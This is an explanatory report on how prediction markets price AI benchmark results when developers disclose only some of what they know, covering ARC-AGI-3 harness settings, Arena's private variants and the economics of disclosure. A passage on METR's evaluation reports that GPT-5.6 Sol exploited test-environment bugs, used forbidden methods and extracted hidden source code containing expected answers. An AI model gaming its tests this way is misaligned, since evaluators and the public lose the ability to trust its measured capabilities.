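# Prediction markets on AI evaluation results when developers disclose only part of what they know

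## How a prediction market prices an AI evaluation result

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payout depends on a future event or a fact not yet published. People have used these markets for decades to bet on elections, and they now also bet on how an AI model will score on a test, when its developer will release it, and which company will lead a ranking. An evaluation result is the outcome of a defined test of an AI model. It can be a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), a rank on a leaderboard, or a finding on whether the model crossed a risk threshold.

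A bet on an AI evaluation result differs from a bet on the weather because somebody often knows the result already. The company that builds the model (the developer) tests it before release, then chooses which results to publish, with which settings and when. This is called selective disclosure. An insider, a trader who has non-public information through work or a contact, can bet on a number that everyone else has to guess. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, gives the usual view that insider trading is "bad for traders, but good for information-seekers". If so, an outsider could infer a developer's private results from the market price. The questions here are how far that holds for AI evaluations, what can prevent it, and when anyone should rely on such a price.

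### From the private test to the published score

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The model has a well-documented result on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games whose rules and goals the model must work out for itself. The nonprofit ARC Prize maintains the benchmark and runs the official tests.

According to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), separate research teams at OpenAI each look after their own metrics and report figures to a central team that publishes them. Those teams cannot compute the official ARC-AGI-3 score alone, because ARC Prize keeps the scored tasks private and requires developers not to retain them. Staff can run the public tasks, but the results are only a rough guide to the official score. When ARC Prize checks outside submissions, it accepts a gap of up to 15 percentage points between public and private scores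 as good agreement.

The benchmark maintainer's staff learn the official number at least as early as the developer does. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that ARC Prize published its scores on launch day. ARC Prize must therefore have tested the model beforehand. Under ARC Prize's policy, staff with a personal interest in a developer must step back from decisions about that developer's tests. The policy lists equity, advisory roles and past or pending jobs as examples of such an interest, but not bets on the score.

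OpenAI then sent Fortune and other outlets an embargoed draft that gave Astra's score as 98.6%. The public launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gave it as 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* helps explain the change. The score depends on the harness, the software that feeds the model its tasks and manages its memory, and on how much reasoning effort the tester allows. With a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features, Astra scored 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% two settings lower, at "high". With ARC Prize's standard harness, its best score was 62.7%. The draft figure probably came from the maximum-effort run, though OpenAI has not said so. Astra had several correct scores on the same benchmark, and a person who knew only one of them could have lost money betting on the result.

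With other benchmarks, different people have the knowledge. The research organisation Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems and has the solutions to all but a holdout set. OpenAI's staff can therefore score a new model on most of those problems without telling anyone. Epoch AI can also run and publish its own tests.

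Arena, a leaderboard built on users' votes, lets developers preview results privately. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer can enter an unreleased model under an anonymous label. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes unless the developer withdraws the model first. It then sends the result to the developer privately and removes the model. Developers may try several variants this way. The voters do not learn whose model they rated.

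### Contracts on scores, dates and ranks

A contract pays $1 if a stated outcome occurs and nothing otherwise. Contracts on AI evaluations cover three kinds of outcome, and traders need different private knowledge for each.

Some contracts depend on a model's score, so the most useful private information is a test result. For example, Struct, a site that displays prediction-market data, lists a contract that paid if a leading AI model reached 90% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. Other contracts depend on timing, such as one on whether OpenAI would release GPT-5.6 by 15 June 2026. For these, knowing the launch schedule is more useful than knowing any score. Release timing can also affect when a score becomes public. When ARC Prize tests an unreleased model, it has up to 30 days after the model's public release to publish the score. An employee can therefore know that a model has passed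 90% and still lose a bet that the public will see such a score by December.

Contracts on rank also depend on rivals. The exchange Kalshi offers contracts on which company will lead the coding table of the benchmark LiveBench at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December 2026. In late August traders were bidding nearly 60 cents for Anthropic, whose model led by about two points, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a news report in Chinese. An eight-member forecasting panel gave Anthropic a median probability of 35.0% and OpenAI 36.7%. Seven of the eight thought the unknown most likely to change the outcome was a coding-specialised version of GPT-5.6. Someone at OpenAI would know whether one was coming, but not what Anthropic was preparing. The panel also gave a 9.5% chance to a win by a company that Kalshi had not listed, in which case all nine contracts pay nothing.

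### How traders meet, and who decides what a contract pays

Kalshi runs an order book, where traders post the prices at which they will buy or sell, and a trade happens when somebody accepts a posted price. If few people post offers, an informed trader can buy only a handful of contracts before the cheap ones run out. Liquidity is how much people can trade before the price moves noticeably.

An automated market maker is a program that always offers to buy and sell, so an employee with a test result can trade at any hour, even if no colleague wants to take the other side. It uses a set formula to raise the price of an outcome as traders buy more of it. Whoever funds the program covers the loss when informed traders win.

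That matters most for internal markets, which an organisation opens only to its own staff, usually for play money or prizes. Google, Microsoft and the CIA have all tried them in small trials, according to a 2026 essay in Asterisk by the builder of Google's current internal market. Many of the people who know a result may be able to trade there, but outsiders do not see the price. On public markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, anyone can see the price, but the people who know the result are a tiny share of possible traders, and rules or contracts may forbid them to bet. Public markets handle billions of dollars a month, mostly on sport, elections and cryptocurrency. They include dozens of markets on AI, according to the essay, and those on which developers will have the top models on given dates have about $25 million in volume.

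Settlement is the decision on what a contract pays, and it needs a named source and a rule. On Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome, which becomes final after two hours if nobody disputes it. Disputes can go to a vote. The FrontierMath contract names Epoch AI as the main source but also allows "a consensus of credible reporting", so it is somewhat unclear whether a score that only the developer has reported would count.

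The time of day at which a contract is settled can also affect its outcome. Forlini found that archived copies of OpenAI's launch page gave Astra's hallucination rate (how often it states falsehoods on OpenAI's internal test) as 4.2% in the early afternoon, 2% by 5:20 p.m. and later 4.2% again. A contract on a published rate below 3% would have paid only if the settling party opened the page while it showed 2%.

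### Why a price of 0.70 is not quite a 70% probability

In this invented example, a contract pays $1 if a model scores at least 90% on some benchmark within six months. The best bid is 69 cents and the best offer is 71, so observers quote the midpoint, 70 cents. Each contract carries a one-cent fee, and traders could earn 4% a year elsewhere. A buyer pays 71 cents plus the fee and gives up about 1.4 cents of interest, so buying makes sense only if they put the probability above roughly 73%. Betting against the outcome costs 31 cents plus the fee and about 0.6 cents of interest, so it makes sense only for someone who puts the probability below roughly 67%. Traders with estimates in between have no reason to trade, so the price can stay at 70 cents whichever of those estimates is right.

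Some platforms shrink this gap by paying traders to wait. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) reports that Polymarket introduced a 4% reward on selected long-dated positions and that Kalshi pays interest on collateral. Interest at 4% would narrow the dead zone in the example to 68–72%. Without interest, the effect is clearest when an outcome is nearly certain. The paper cites a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. The "no" side traded at about 96 cents for months because a buyer had to lock up money for most of a year to earn the remaining four. For the same reason, an employee who has already seen a winning score will not pay a full dollar for a contract that settles in December.

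Risk widens the gap further. The buyer at 71 cents stakes 71 to win 29, so a cautious person wants a lower price. *Application of the Kelly Criterion to Prediction Markets* (2024) attributes the usual mismatch between price and probability to this lopsided payout and to risk aversion arising from investors' other holdings. An employee with shares in the developer might even buy the side they expect to lose, as insurance against a bad launch.

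*Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) cites the economist Charles Manski's result that when traders differ in beliefs or in appetite for risk, a price does not determine their average belief. If every trader has the same budget and spends all of it on the side that looks underpriced, a price of 0.70 means that 70% of traders believe the probability is above 0.70. Their average belief could be about 0.91, if those 70% are certain of success and the rest are just below 0.70, or about 0.49, if the 70% are just above 0.70 and the rest think success is impossible. This is an extreme case because real traders do not stake everything, but no amount of extra liquidity would remove the ambiguity.

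Finally, the quoted price may be old. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) lists stale quotes and shallow order books among the reasons prices differ from beliefs, and markets on AI results can have both problems. The FrontierMath contract, for example, drew 365 traders and $191,000 in volume over its whole life.

### Calibration, the Brier score and private information

The usual check on prices is calibration, which means that events priced at 70% should happen about 70% of the time. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured calibration on 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that it varies by subject. On Kalshi, political contracts priced at 75 cents paid out about 89% of the time, and weather contracts at the same price about 69%. Le's categories include sport, finance and entertainment but not AI evaluations, so the paper provides no correction factor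 for benchmark contracts.

Calibration needs many events. The Brier score also gives a mark to each forecast: the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better. Three invented contracts show the sum:

| Contract | Price | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model scores at least 90% | 0.70 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Release by June | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 |
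| Company leads the leaderboard | 0.60 | 0 | 0.36 |

The mean is 0.49 / 3, or about 0.16. A forecaster who always answers 0.50 gets 0.25. The score rewards honesty. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) proves that if the true probability is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest at *p* = *q*.

In a standard decomposition, the Brier score equals the uncertainty of the questions plus the calibration error minus "resolution", which measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. Suppose there are 100 contracts on scores that developers have already measured, and 50 will pay. If every price is 0.50, calibration is perfect and the Brier score is 0.25. If traders instead use public evidence to sort the contracts into 50 at 0.70, of which 35 pay, and 50 at 0.30, of which 15 pay, calibration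 is still perfect and the score improves to 0.21. The developers' staff, who have the results, would score 0. The remaining 0.21 is due entirely to private information that never reached the price, and a calibration chart would not show it.

Traders can earn a good Brier score from public evidence alone, such as earlier models' scores, a rival's launch or a hint in an interview. A good score therefore does not show that information aggregation (the process by which a price comes to reflect what traders collectively know) has worked. A direct test would need a record of when the developer's staff learned each result, the market prices from then until publication, and a good forecast from public information for the same dates. Aggregation would have worked if, before anything leaked, prices moved toward the private result and were more accurate than the public forecast.

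No published study appears to have run that test on AI evaluation results. The nearest is *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), an experiment in which language models receive separate pieces of private information and trade with one another at prices that adjust automatically to their purchases. Unlike outsiders trying to assess a real developer, the experimenters know exactly what information each trader received. But the traders are programs, the experimenters set up the hidden fact, and nobody in the experiment can decide whether to publish it.

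## What AI developers publish about their evaluations and what they withhold

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 for openness about how they build, test and distribute their main models. Most of the companies publish evaluations of capability and risk, but they usually disclose too little about their methods for anyone to repeat the tests. Only some let outsiders test a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers cannot tell how much of a score comes from memorization.

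The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) notes that the criteria changed between the two editions. The set of companies changed too. The index covers only what companies have described, and nobody outside a company can count the results it never mentioned. Most of what is known about selective disclosure therefore comes from cases where an outsider ran the test, collected the data or negotiated the right to publish. Those cases may not be typical.

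### Choosing which benchmarks to show

OpenAI opened its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra with three results at or near the maximum: 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a security benchmark. The programmer Simon Willison also lists a score of 42.4% on a second security benchmark, ExploitGym, in his notes on the launch. OpenAI left that score out of its opening. This is a mild case of selective disclosure, because both security scores are public.

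A missing score is harder to interpret. Willison noticed that Fable 5, Anthropic's rival model, had no published result on ARC-AGI-3 at the time. The public record doesn't show whether Anthropic saw a poor score and withheld it or never asked for a test.

### One model, several correct scores

OpenAI already knew how much the test settings mattered on ARC-AGI-3 when it launched Astra. Five weeks earlier, it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), about the low scores of its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One setting lets the model keep its earlier reasoning from turn to turn, and the other condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue. With both on, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

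The harness on which Astra scored 99.9%, which ARC Prize calls the "Provider Adapter", uses the same two features. ARC Prize's results at four levels of reasoning effort show how much more the harness mattered than the effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

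ARC Prize argues that the two harnesses serve different purposes. The standard one compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize has promised to report both results from now on.

The most widely spread comparison, Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, mixed results from different harnesses. The Next Web, which had printed the comparison in its own launch coverage, later traced it and found that Sol's figure came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. Readers could correct the error within days because an independent body had published the whole table. If only OpenAI had been able to run the test, readers would have had whichever figure OpenAI chose to publish.

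The scoring rule can matter as much as the harness. METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own, reports a model's "50% time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR measures the length of software tasks by timing skilled people on them, then gives the model the same tasks and estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to its success rate by task length.

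With GPT-5.6 Sol the answer depended on how METR treated cheating. The model sometimes exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden methods, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
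| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and the highest figure is far beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably.

How METR counts cheating mattered much less for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model. METR estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes under the usual rule and 3 hours 50 minutes when it counted cheating as success. For Sol, the same change multiplies the estimate by more than 20. A contract on whether Sol's time horizon exceeded 24 hours would resolve No under the usual rule and Yes under either of the others. Even an OpenAI employee who had watched every test run would need to know how METR would score them to predict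 the resolution.

### The private variants on Chatbot Arena

The most detailed study of hidden results is about Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Users see two anonymous answers to their prompt and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model *i* a strength π_i and sets the probability that *i* beats *j* at π_i / (π_i + π_j).

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) set out to count the models that developers had tested on the leaderboard without publishing a score. Several of the authors work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer votes than its competitors, and they acknowledge that this gave them a stake in the outcome.

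Arena removes private tests from the data it releases, so the team collected about 5,800 battles from the live site between January and March 2025. They asked the anonymous models who had made them, and attributed a model to a company if it named that company consistently over several prompts. By this count, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and Google had 10. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images, for a total of 43. The startup Reka had one, and the team found none from academic labs. Cohere had four, which the team had entered for the study.

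Some attributions may be mistaken, because a model's answer about who made it can be wrong. The team published its list of code names and invited corrections. The collection period also included the preparations for Llama 4, which makes Meta look unusual beside companies that launched nothing in those months. The abstract of the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* does not name Meta and refers only to "one provider". More importantly, the team could count the variants but not see their scores, so it could establish that Meta had many chances to pick a winner but not how much Meta gained by doing so.

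### Why the best of 27 scores is too high

Suppose a developer enters 27 variants that voters like equally well. All have the same true rating, but each score includes a random error because each variant gets a limited number of votes. The standard error is the typical size of that error. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, each variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard errors above the true rating. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.977²⁷, or about 47%.

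If the developer publishes only the highest score among the 27 variants, that score will be about 2.0 standard errors too high on average. The bias is 0.56 standard errors with two variants, 1.54 with ten and 2.25 with fifty. Each added variant increases the bias by less, so a developer gets most of the benefit from the first few. The Bradley–Terry calculation does not correct for this bias because it treats the votes as a fair sample of each model's contests.

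Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two final release candidates for the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena objected in its published reply that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so there was no evidence of a real difference. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can hide the lower score can still publish one that is higher by chance. The margins were about 20 points each way, which implies a standard error of roughly 11 if they are the usual 95% intervals. With that much error, two identical models will often differ by 17 points by chance alone, and the best of 27 equal variants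 would look about 22 points better than it was.

Arena had a stronger case against the paper's simulation. The paper's summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while its main text gives about 50 points from twenty. Both can't be right under the same assumptions, since more variants should produce a larger gain. Arena pointed out that the result depends on how widely the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose themselves. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes come in.

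Those figures imply a standard error of about 5 points. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so at Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes it would be between 8 and 9 points, and the best of 27 equally capable variants would gain about 17 points by chance. That is far below 100 points, but four other models fell within a gap of that size in the Aya experiment.

Variants usually differ in quality, so when a developer picks the one with the highest score, its lead is partly real and partly luck. Fresh votes remove the luck and leave the real difference, which is why Arena argues that private testing helps developers find their best models. A trader who has seen only the winning variant's private score should therefore expect the public score to be somewhat lower.

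### Other complaints, and what Arena changed

Singh and colleagues also found that companies with many models on the site collected more of its users' prompts, which they could use for training. They estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data. To test how much this data helps, the team trained three versions of a model with different shares of it. On ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts, the share of comparisons won against a Llama model rose from 23.5% for the version trained without Arena data to 49.9% for the version trained with 70% Arena data. Scores on a general knowledge test didn't improve. Arena replied that an AI model, not human voters, judges ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't measure gains on the live leaderboard. Still, the experiment suggests that a high rating can reflect how well a model is tuned to Arena's users more than its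 general ability.

The paper ends with five recommendations. Arena has adopted one of them in full, judging by Arena's current policy:

| Recommendation by Singh and colleagues | Arena's current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Developers receive private scores and may withdraw a variant |
| Cap private variants, for example at three at a time | Developers may test several, as far as Arena's capacity allows |
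| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | Arena decides case by case |
| Show users the pairs whose ranking is least certain | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments |
| List every model removed from voting | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena responded to the charge that it had an unstated policy favouring big companies by saying that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could use them. It added that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But it also promised to say explicitly that all developers may test several variants, which suggests that its earlier wording had not made this clear.

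Arena's main remedy is to collect new votes after a model's release. It first promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 of these votes had come in, but only if more than ten models had been in private testing at once. The current rule covers any model that a developer tested anonymously before release, with no stated number of votes. New votes address luck in the published score, but they don't show outsiders how the unpublished variants performed.

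Meta entered a different version of Llama 4 Maverick in Arena from the one it released, so new votes on that entry would not have measured the released model. In an April 2025 statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its "experimental" entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the disputed battles and added the downloadable version of Maverick as a separate entry. Anyone betting on "Llama 4 Maverick's Arena score" that week would have needed to know which version the bet covered.

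If a developer wants a score on Arena's public leaderboard before a model's general release, Arena now requires the developer to confirm in writing that the tested model and the released model are identical. Arena removes the entry if they turn out to differ.

### When results come out

A developer can choose a release date after seeing its private result from Arena. Under the early-release rule, the score can also appear up to two weeks before the model is generally available.

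Some indirect evidence suggests that developers choose when to release their scores for strategic reasons. Singh and colleagues list several occasions when the top place on Arena changed hands within days. A Gemini model from Google took it on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model on 20 November, and another Gemini model on 21 November. Singh and colleagues think it unlikely that Google developed and tested the second Gemini in that one week, so it probably had several variants in testing at once. That seems right, but it doesn't prove that Google held back a finished score until OpenAI's model had taken first place. Proving that would require Google's internal dates.

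Outside evaluators also have to guess when developers began using a model internally. When METR projected how capable OpenAI's models might become in the six months after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it moved the starting date earlier in case OpenAI had been using similarly capable models internally before the release.

### What outside evaluators may say

METR disclosed that it tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. The two organizations had an informal understanding that the review was meant to protect confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

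The agreement gave METR access that outsiders lack, including the model's raw reasoning and a version without the usual safeguards, but it also left METR dependent on what OpenAI told it. In evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on assurances it did not independently verify, including that OpenAI knew of no evidence contradicting METR's core results and had shared any technique known to raise performance drastically. After its own measurement of Sol failed, METR relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far ahead of the state of the art.

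A report published on these terms is still good evidence about the model, particularly when it is as frank about cheating as METR's. Outsiders learn much less from the absence of a report, because an evaluator bound by such an agreement may be unable to explain why it has published nothing.

### What the law makes public

Three sets of rules now limit what developers can withhold, mostly about serious risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results and how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security if published.

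The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks send the European Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a detailed report on each such model, including its evaluations. They publish only summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher on transparency than other companies. Most of the difference came from topics such as usage policies, so the finding is weak evidence that the code has led developers to disclose more evaluation results.

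New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

None of these rules requires a developer to publish its score on an ordinary capability benchmark or to reveal how many variants it tried. They are more useful for contracts on whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, since California requires developers to publish a summary of the findings by release day. When a company uses a model only internally, SB 53 requires it to send summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but not to publish them. State officials may therefore know about a dangerous capability that outside traders don't.

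## How silence from a developer affects beliefs and contracts

When a developer publishes no score on a benchmark, traders still have to price contracts on the result. They can keep their earlier estimate of the score or treat the silence as a sign that it was bad. Economists have studied this choice since the early 1980s, mostly in cases where salesmen or company managers withhold information. How far traders should lower their estimate depends on why they think the developer is silent. A contract's fair price then depends on its wording, so two contracts on the same test of the same model can have very different fair prices.

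### How silence unravels

Suppose everyone knows that a developer has tested its model, and the score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If outsiders ignore silence, they estimate a silent developer's score at 50, so a developer with a score above 50 gains by publishing. Once outsiders realize this, they conclude that a silent developer's score is between 0 and 50, and lower their estimate to 25. A developer with a score above 25 then gains by publishing too, so the estimate falls to 12.5, and so on. In the end only a score of 0 stays hidden, and outsiders guess it correctly. Economists call this process unravelling.

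Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses boxes of apples to show how buyers interpret what a seller leaves out. The seller may label a box vaguely but may not lie, and buyers know that a box holds at most 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. If the label reads "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. This is fairly obvious when sellers compete, but Grossman found it remarkable that the argument also works for a monopolist, whom buyers can't compare with a rival.

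In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can hide any of them but cannot falsify them. The salesman can always report everything, so whatever he does report must leave the buyer with an estimate at least as high as the full data would. Because a rational buyer's estimates are right on average and these are never too low, they must be right every time, so the salesman has hidden nothing that would change the estimate.

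Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of results, which is closer to the situation of someone reading a launch announcement. In one equilibrium, the salesman shows his best results and the buyer assumes that each missing one is no better than the worst one shown. For example, if a developer runs ten comparable tests with independent scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 and publishes four, the lowest of which is 80, a reader should expect the other six to average about 40.

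That reader needs to know that there were ten tests. Milgrom assumed that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. He suggested that others might study a salesman whose number of results nobody can verify, but he didn't pursue the idea himself. Outsiders usually can't verify how many results an AI developer has. Singh and colleagues, for example, had to question anonymous models on Arena to find out how many private variants Meta had entered.

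Unravelling also requires the developer to want outsiders to think the score is high. That seems a safe assumption for most capability benchmarks, but a developer might prefer to hide a high score on a test of hacking ability, and silence should then raise outsiders' estimate of the capability. A developer may also hide a strong result for a few weeks so that rivals don't know what score to beat. Finally, unravelling requires outsiders to draw an inference from silence, and experimenters have tested in the laboratory whether people do so.

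### When publishing has a cost

In 1983 Verrecchia showed that unravelling stops early if disclosure is costly. For example, a developer might have to pay for an outside test, or a detailed result might help its competitors.

Suppose scores range from 0 to 1, again with all values equally likely, and publishing lowers the developer's payoff by *c* on the same scale. If developers hide every score below some threshold *t*, outsiders' fair estimate after silence is *t*/2. A developer exactly at the threshold gets *t* − *c* by publishing and *t*/2 by staying silent. The two payoffs are equal when *t* = 2*c*. If *c* is 0.05, developers hide scores below 0.10, and outsiders should estimate a silent developer's score at 0.05.

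With costs of that size, silence therefore looks nearly as bad as before. A developer would hide the whole lower half of the range only if the cost reached 0.25. The cost could be that high for a result that exposes a trade secret, but this seems unlikely for a single percentage on a benchmark that everyone already reports.

### When outsiders doubt that a result exists

In a model that Dye published in 1985, and that Jung and Kwon analysed further in 1988, developers can hide much more. Publication is free, but outsiders aren't sure that the developer has a result. A developer with no result can't prove that it has none, so a developer with a bad result can pass for one that never ran the test.

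Let *p* be the probability that the developer has a result, and keep the score evenly spread from 0 to 1. The developer publishes scores above a threshold *t* and hides the rest. Silence can then arise in two ways:

- With probability 1 − *p* the developer has no result, and the average score of such a model, if somebody tested it, would be 1/2.
- With probability *p* × *t* the developer has a result below the threshold, and these hidden scores average *t*/2.

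The fair estimate after silence is the average of 1/2 and *t*/2, weighted by those two probabilities:

estimate = [(1 − *p*)/2 + *pt*²/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pt*]

A developer exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so this estimate has to equal *t*. Setting the two equal and multiplying out gives

*pt*² + 2(1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*) = 0

and the positive solution is

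*t* = √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*)).

For *p* = 0.7, √0.3 is about 0.548, so *t* is 0.548/1.548, or about 0.35. The developer hides scores below 0.35, which is also outsiders' fair estimate of the score when they hear nothing. The overall probability of silence is √(1 − *p*), and the probability that a silent developer is hiding a score is 1 − √(1 − *p*).

| Probability that the developer has a result | Threshold, and estimate after silence | Probability of silence | Chance that silence hides a result |
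|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

As *p* approaches 1, the threshold slowly approaches 0 and full unravelling returns. Even when outsiders are 99% sure that a result exists, developers can hide the bottom 9% of scores.

News that the developer has probably run the benchmark also lowers the estimate after silence, even if nobody has learned anything about the score. If a reporter's finding raises *p* from 0.7 to 0.9, a trader who still sees no published result should cut the estimate from 0.35 to 0.24.

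The estimate of 0.35 is an average over two cases, so the score isn't necessarily close to it. With *p* at 0.7, there's a 55% chance that the developer has no result, in which case the score could be anything, and a 45% chance that it is hiding a result, which averages 0.18. A contract that pays if an independent test later puts the score above 0.5 is worth 0.50 at the start and about 0.27 after silence, because only a developer without a result could still have a model that scores that high.

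In practice nobody knows *p*, the probability that a developer has a score. Big developers almost certainly run the well-known benchmarks before a launch, so *p* is probably near 1 for those. A developer can more plausibly say it has no score on a small or new benchmark, or on one where an outside body runs the official test, as ARC Prize does.

### What happens when outsiders can find the result themselves

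Results also come from leaks to journalists and from research groups that run their own tests. Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer (2020) added such a source to Dye's model in *The effect of exogenous information on voluntary disclosure and market quality*. Their source is a financial analyst who sometimes discovers what a company's manager may know and always publishes it, whether it is good or bad.

They found that the analyst's effect on the manager depends on the chance that the analyst finds nothing when the manager also has nothing, divided by the chance that the analyst finds nothing when the manager has a result. If this ratio is above 1, the analyst's silence makes it more likely that the manager has nothing. The manager's own silence then looks less suspicious, so the manager discloses less than with no analyst, which they call crowding out. If the ratio is below 1, the manager's silence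 looks more suspicious and the manager discloses more, which they call crowding in.

In the uniform example with *p* = 0.7, the developer's threshold stays at 0.35 if outsiders are equally likely to find a result whether or not the developer has one. If half of all existing results leak and outsiders never learn a result the developer doesn't have, the ratio is 1/0.5 = 2 and the threshold rises to about 0.40. If outsiders instead test the model half of the time when the developer hasn't, and never when it has, the ratio is 0.5 and the threshold falls to about 0.30.

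Frenkel and colleagues expect crowding out when results exist only inside a company, as with clinical trials or test drilling. Evaluations of unreleased AI models seem similar, because outsiders who learn a score usually learn it from someone who works with the developer. After release, outsiders can run benchmarks that the developer never tried, so crowding in becomes possible.

Frenkel and colleagues prove that leaks leave the public better informed overall, even when they make developers more secretive. In the leak example, developers voluntarily publish in about 42% of cases, down from 45% without leaks. But the share of cases in which a result exists but stays hidden drops from 25% to 14%, and the mean squared error of outsiders' estimates falls from 0.042 to 0.035. Outsiders' estimates improve because leaks can expose the very worst scores, while the extra secrecy covers only scores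 close to the old threshold, for which the estimate after silence was already about right.

Some evidence for crowding out comes from the stock market. Frenkel and colleagues report that companies that lost analysts when brokerage firms merged or closed began to offer more earnings guidance. Balakrishnan, Billings and colleagues (2013) also found, in *Shaping Liquidity*, that firms volunteer information in response to changes in its public supply, and that this makes their shares noticeably easier to trade. Listed companies have a strong reason to care about that, but an AI developer gains little if a contract on its benchmark score becomes easier to trade, so the finding may not apply to AI developers.

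Outside reports and rumours complicate the analysis for AI. Frenkel and colleagues show that managers disclose more, though never everything, when they fear that an analyst's report will embarrass them for keeping quiet. *Strategic Disclosure with Fake and Real News* (Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer, 2024) studies outside news that may be real or fake, where real news is more likely when the manager has information. In that setting, no fixed rule, such as "publish everything above 0.35", is an equilibrium. Traders who see an unconfirmed score on social media and no comment from the developer therefore can't use Dye's simple formula.

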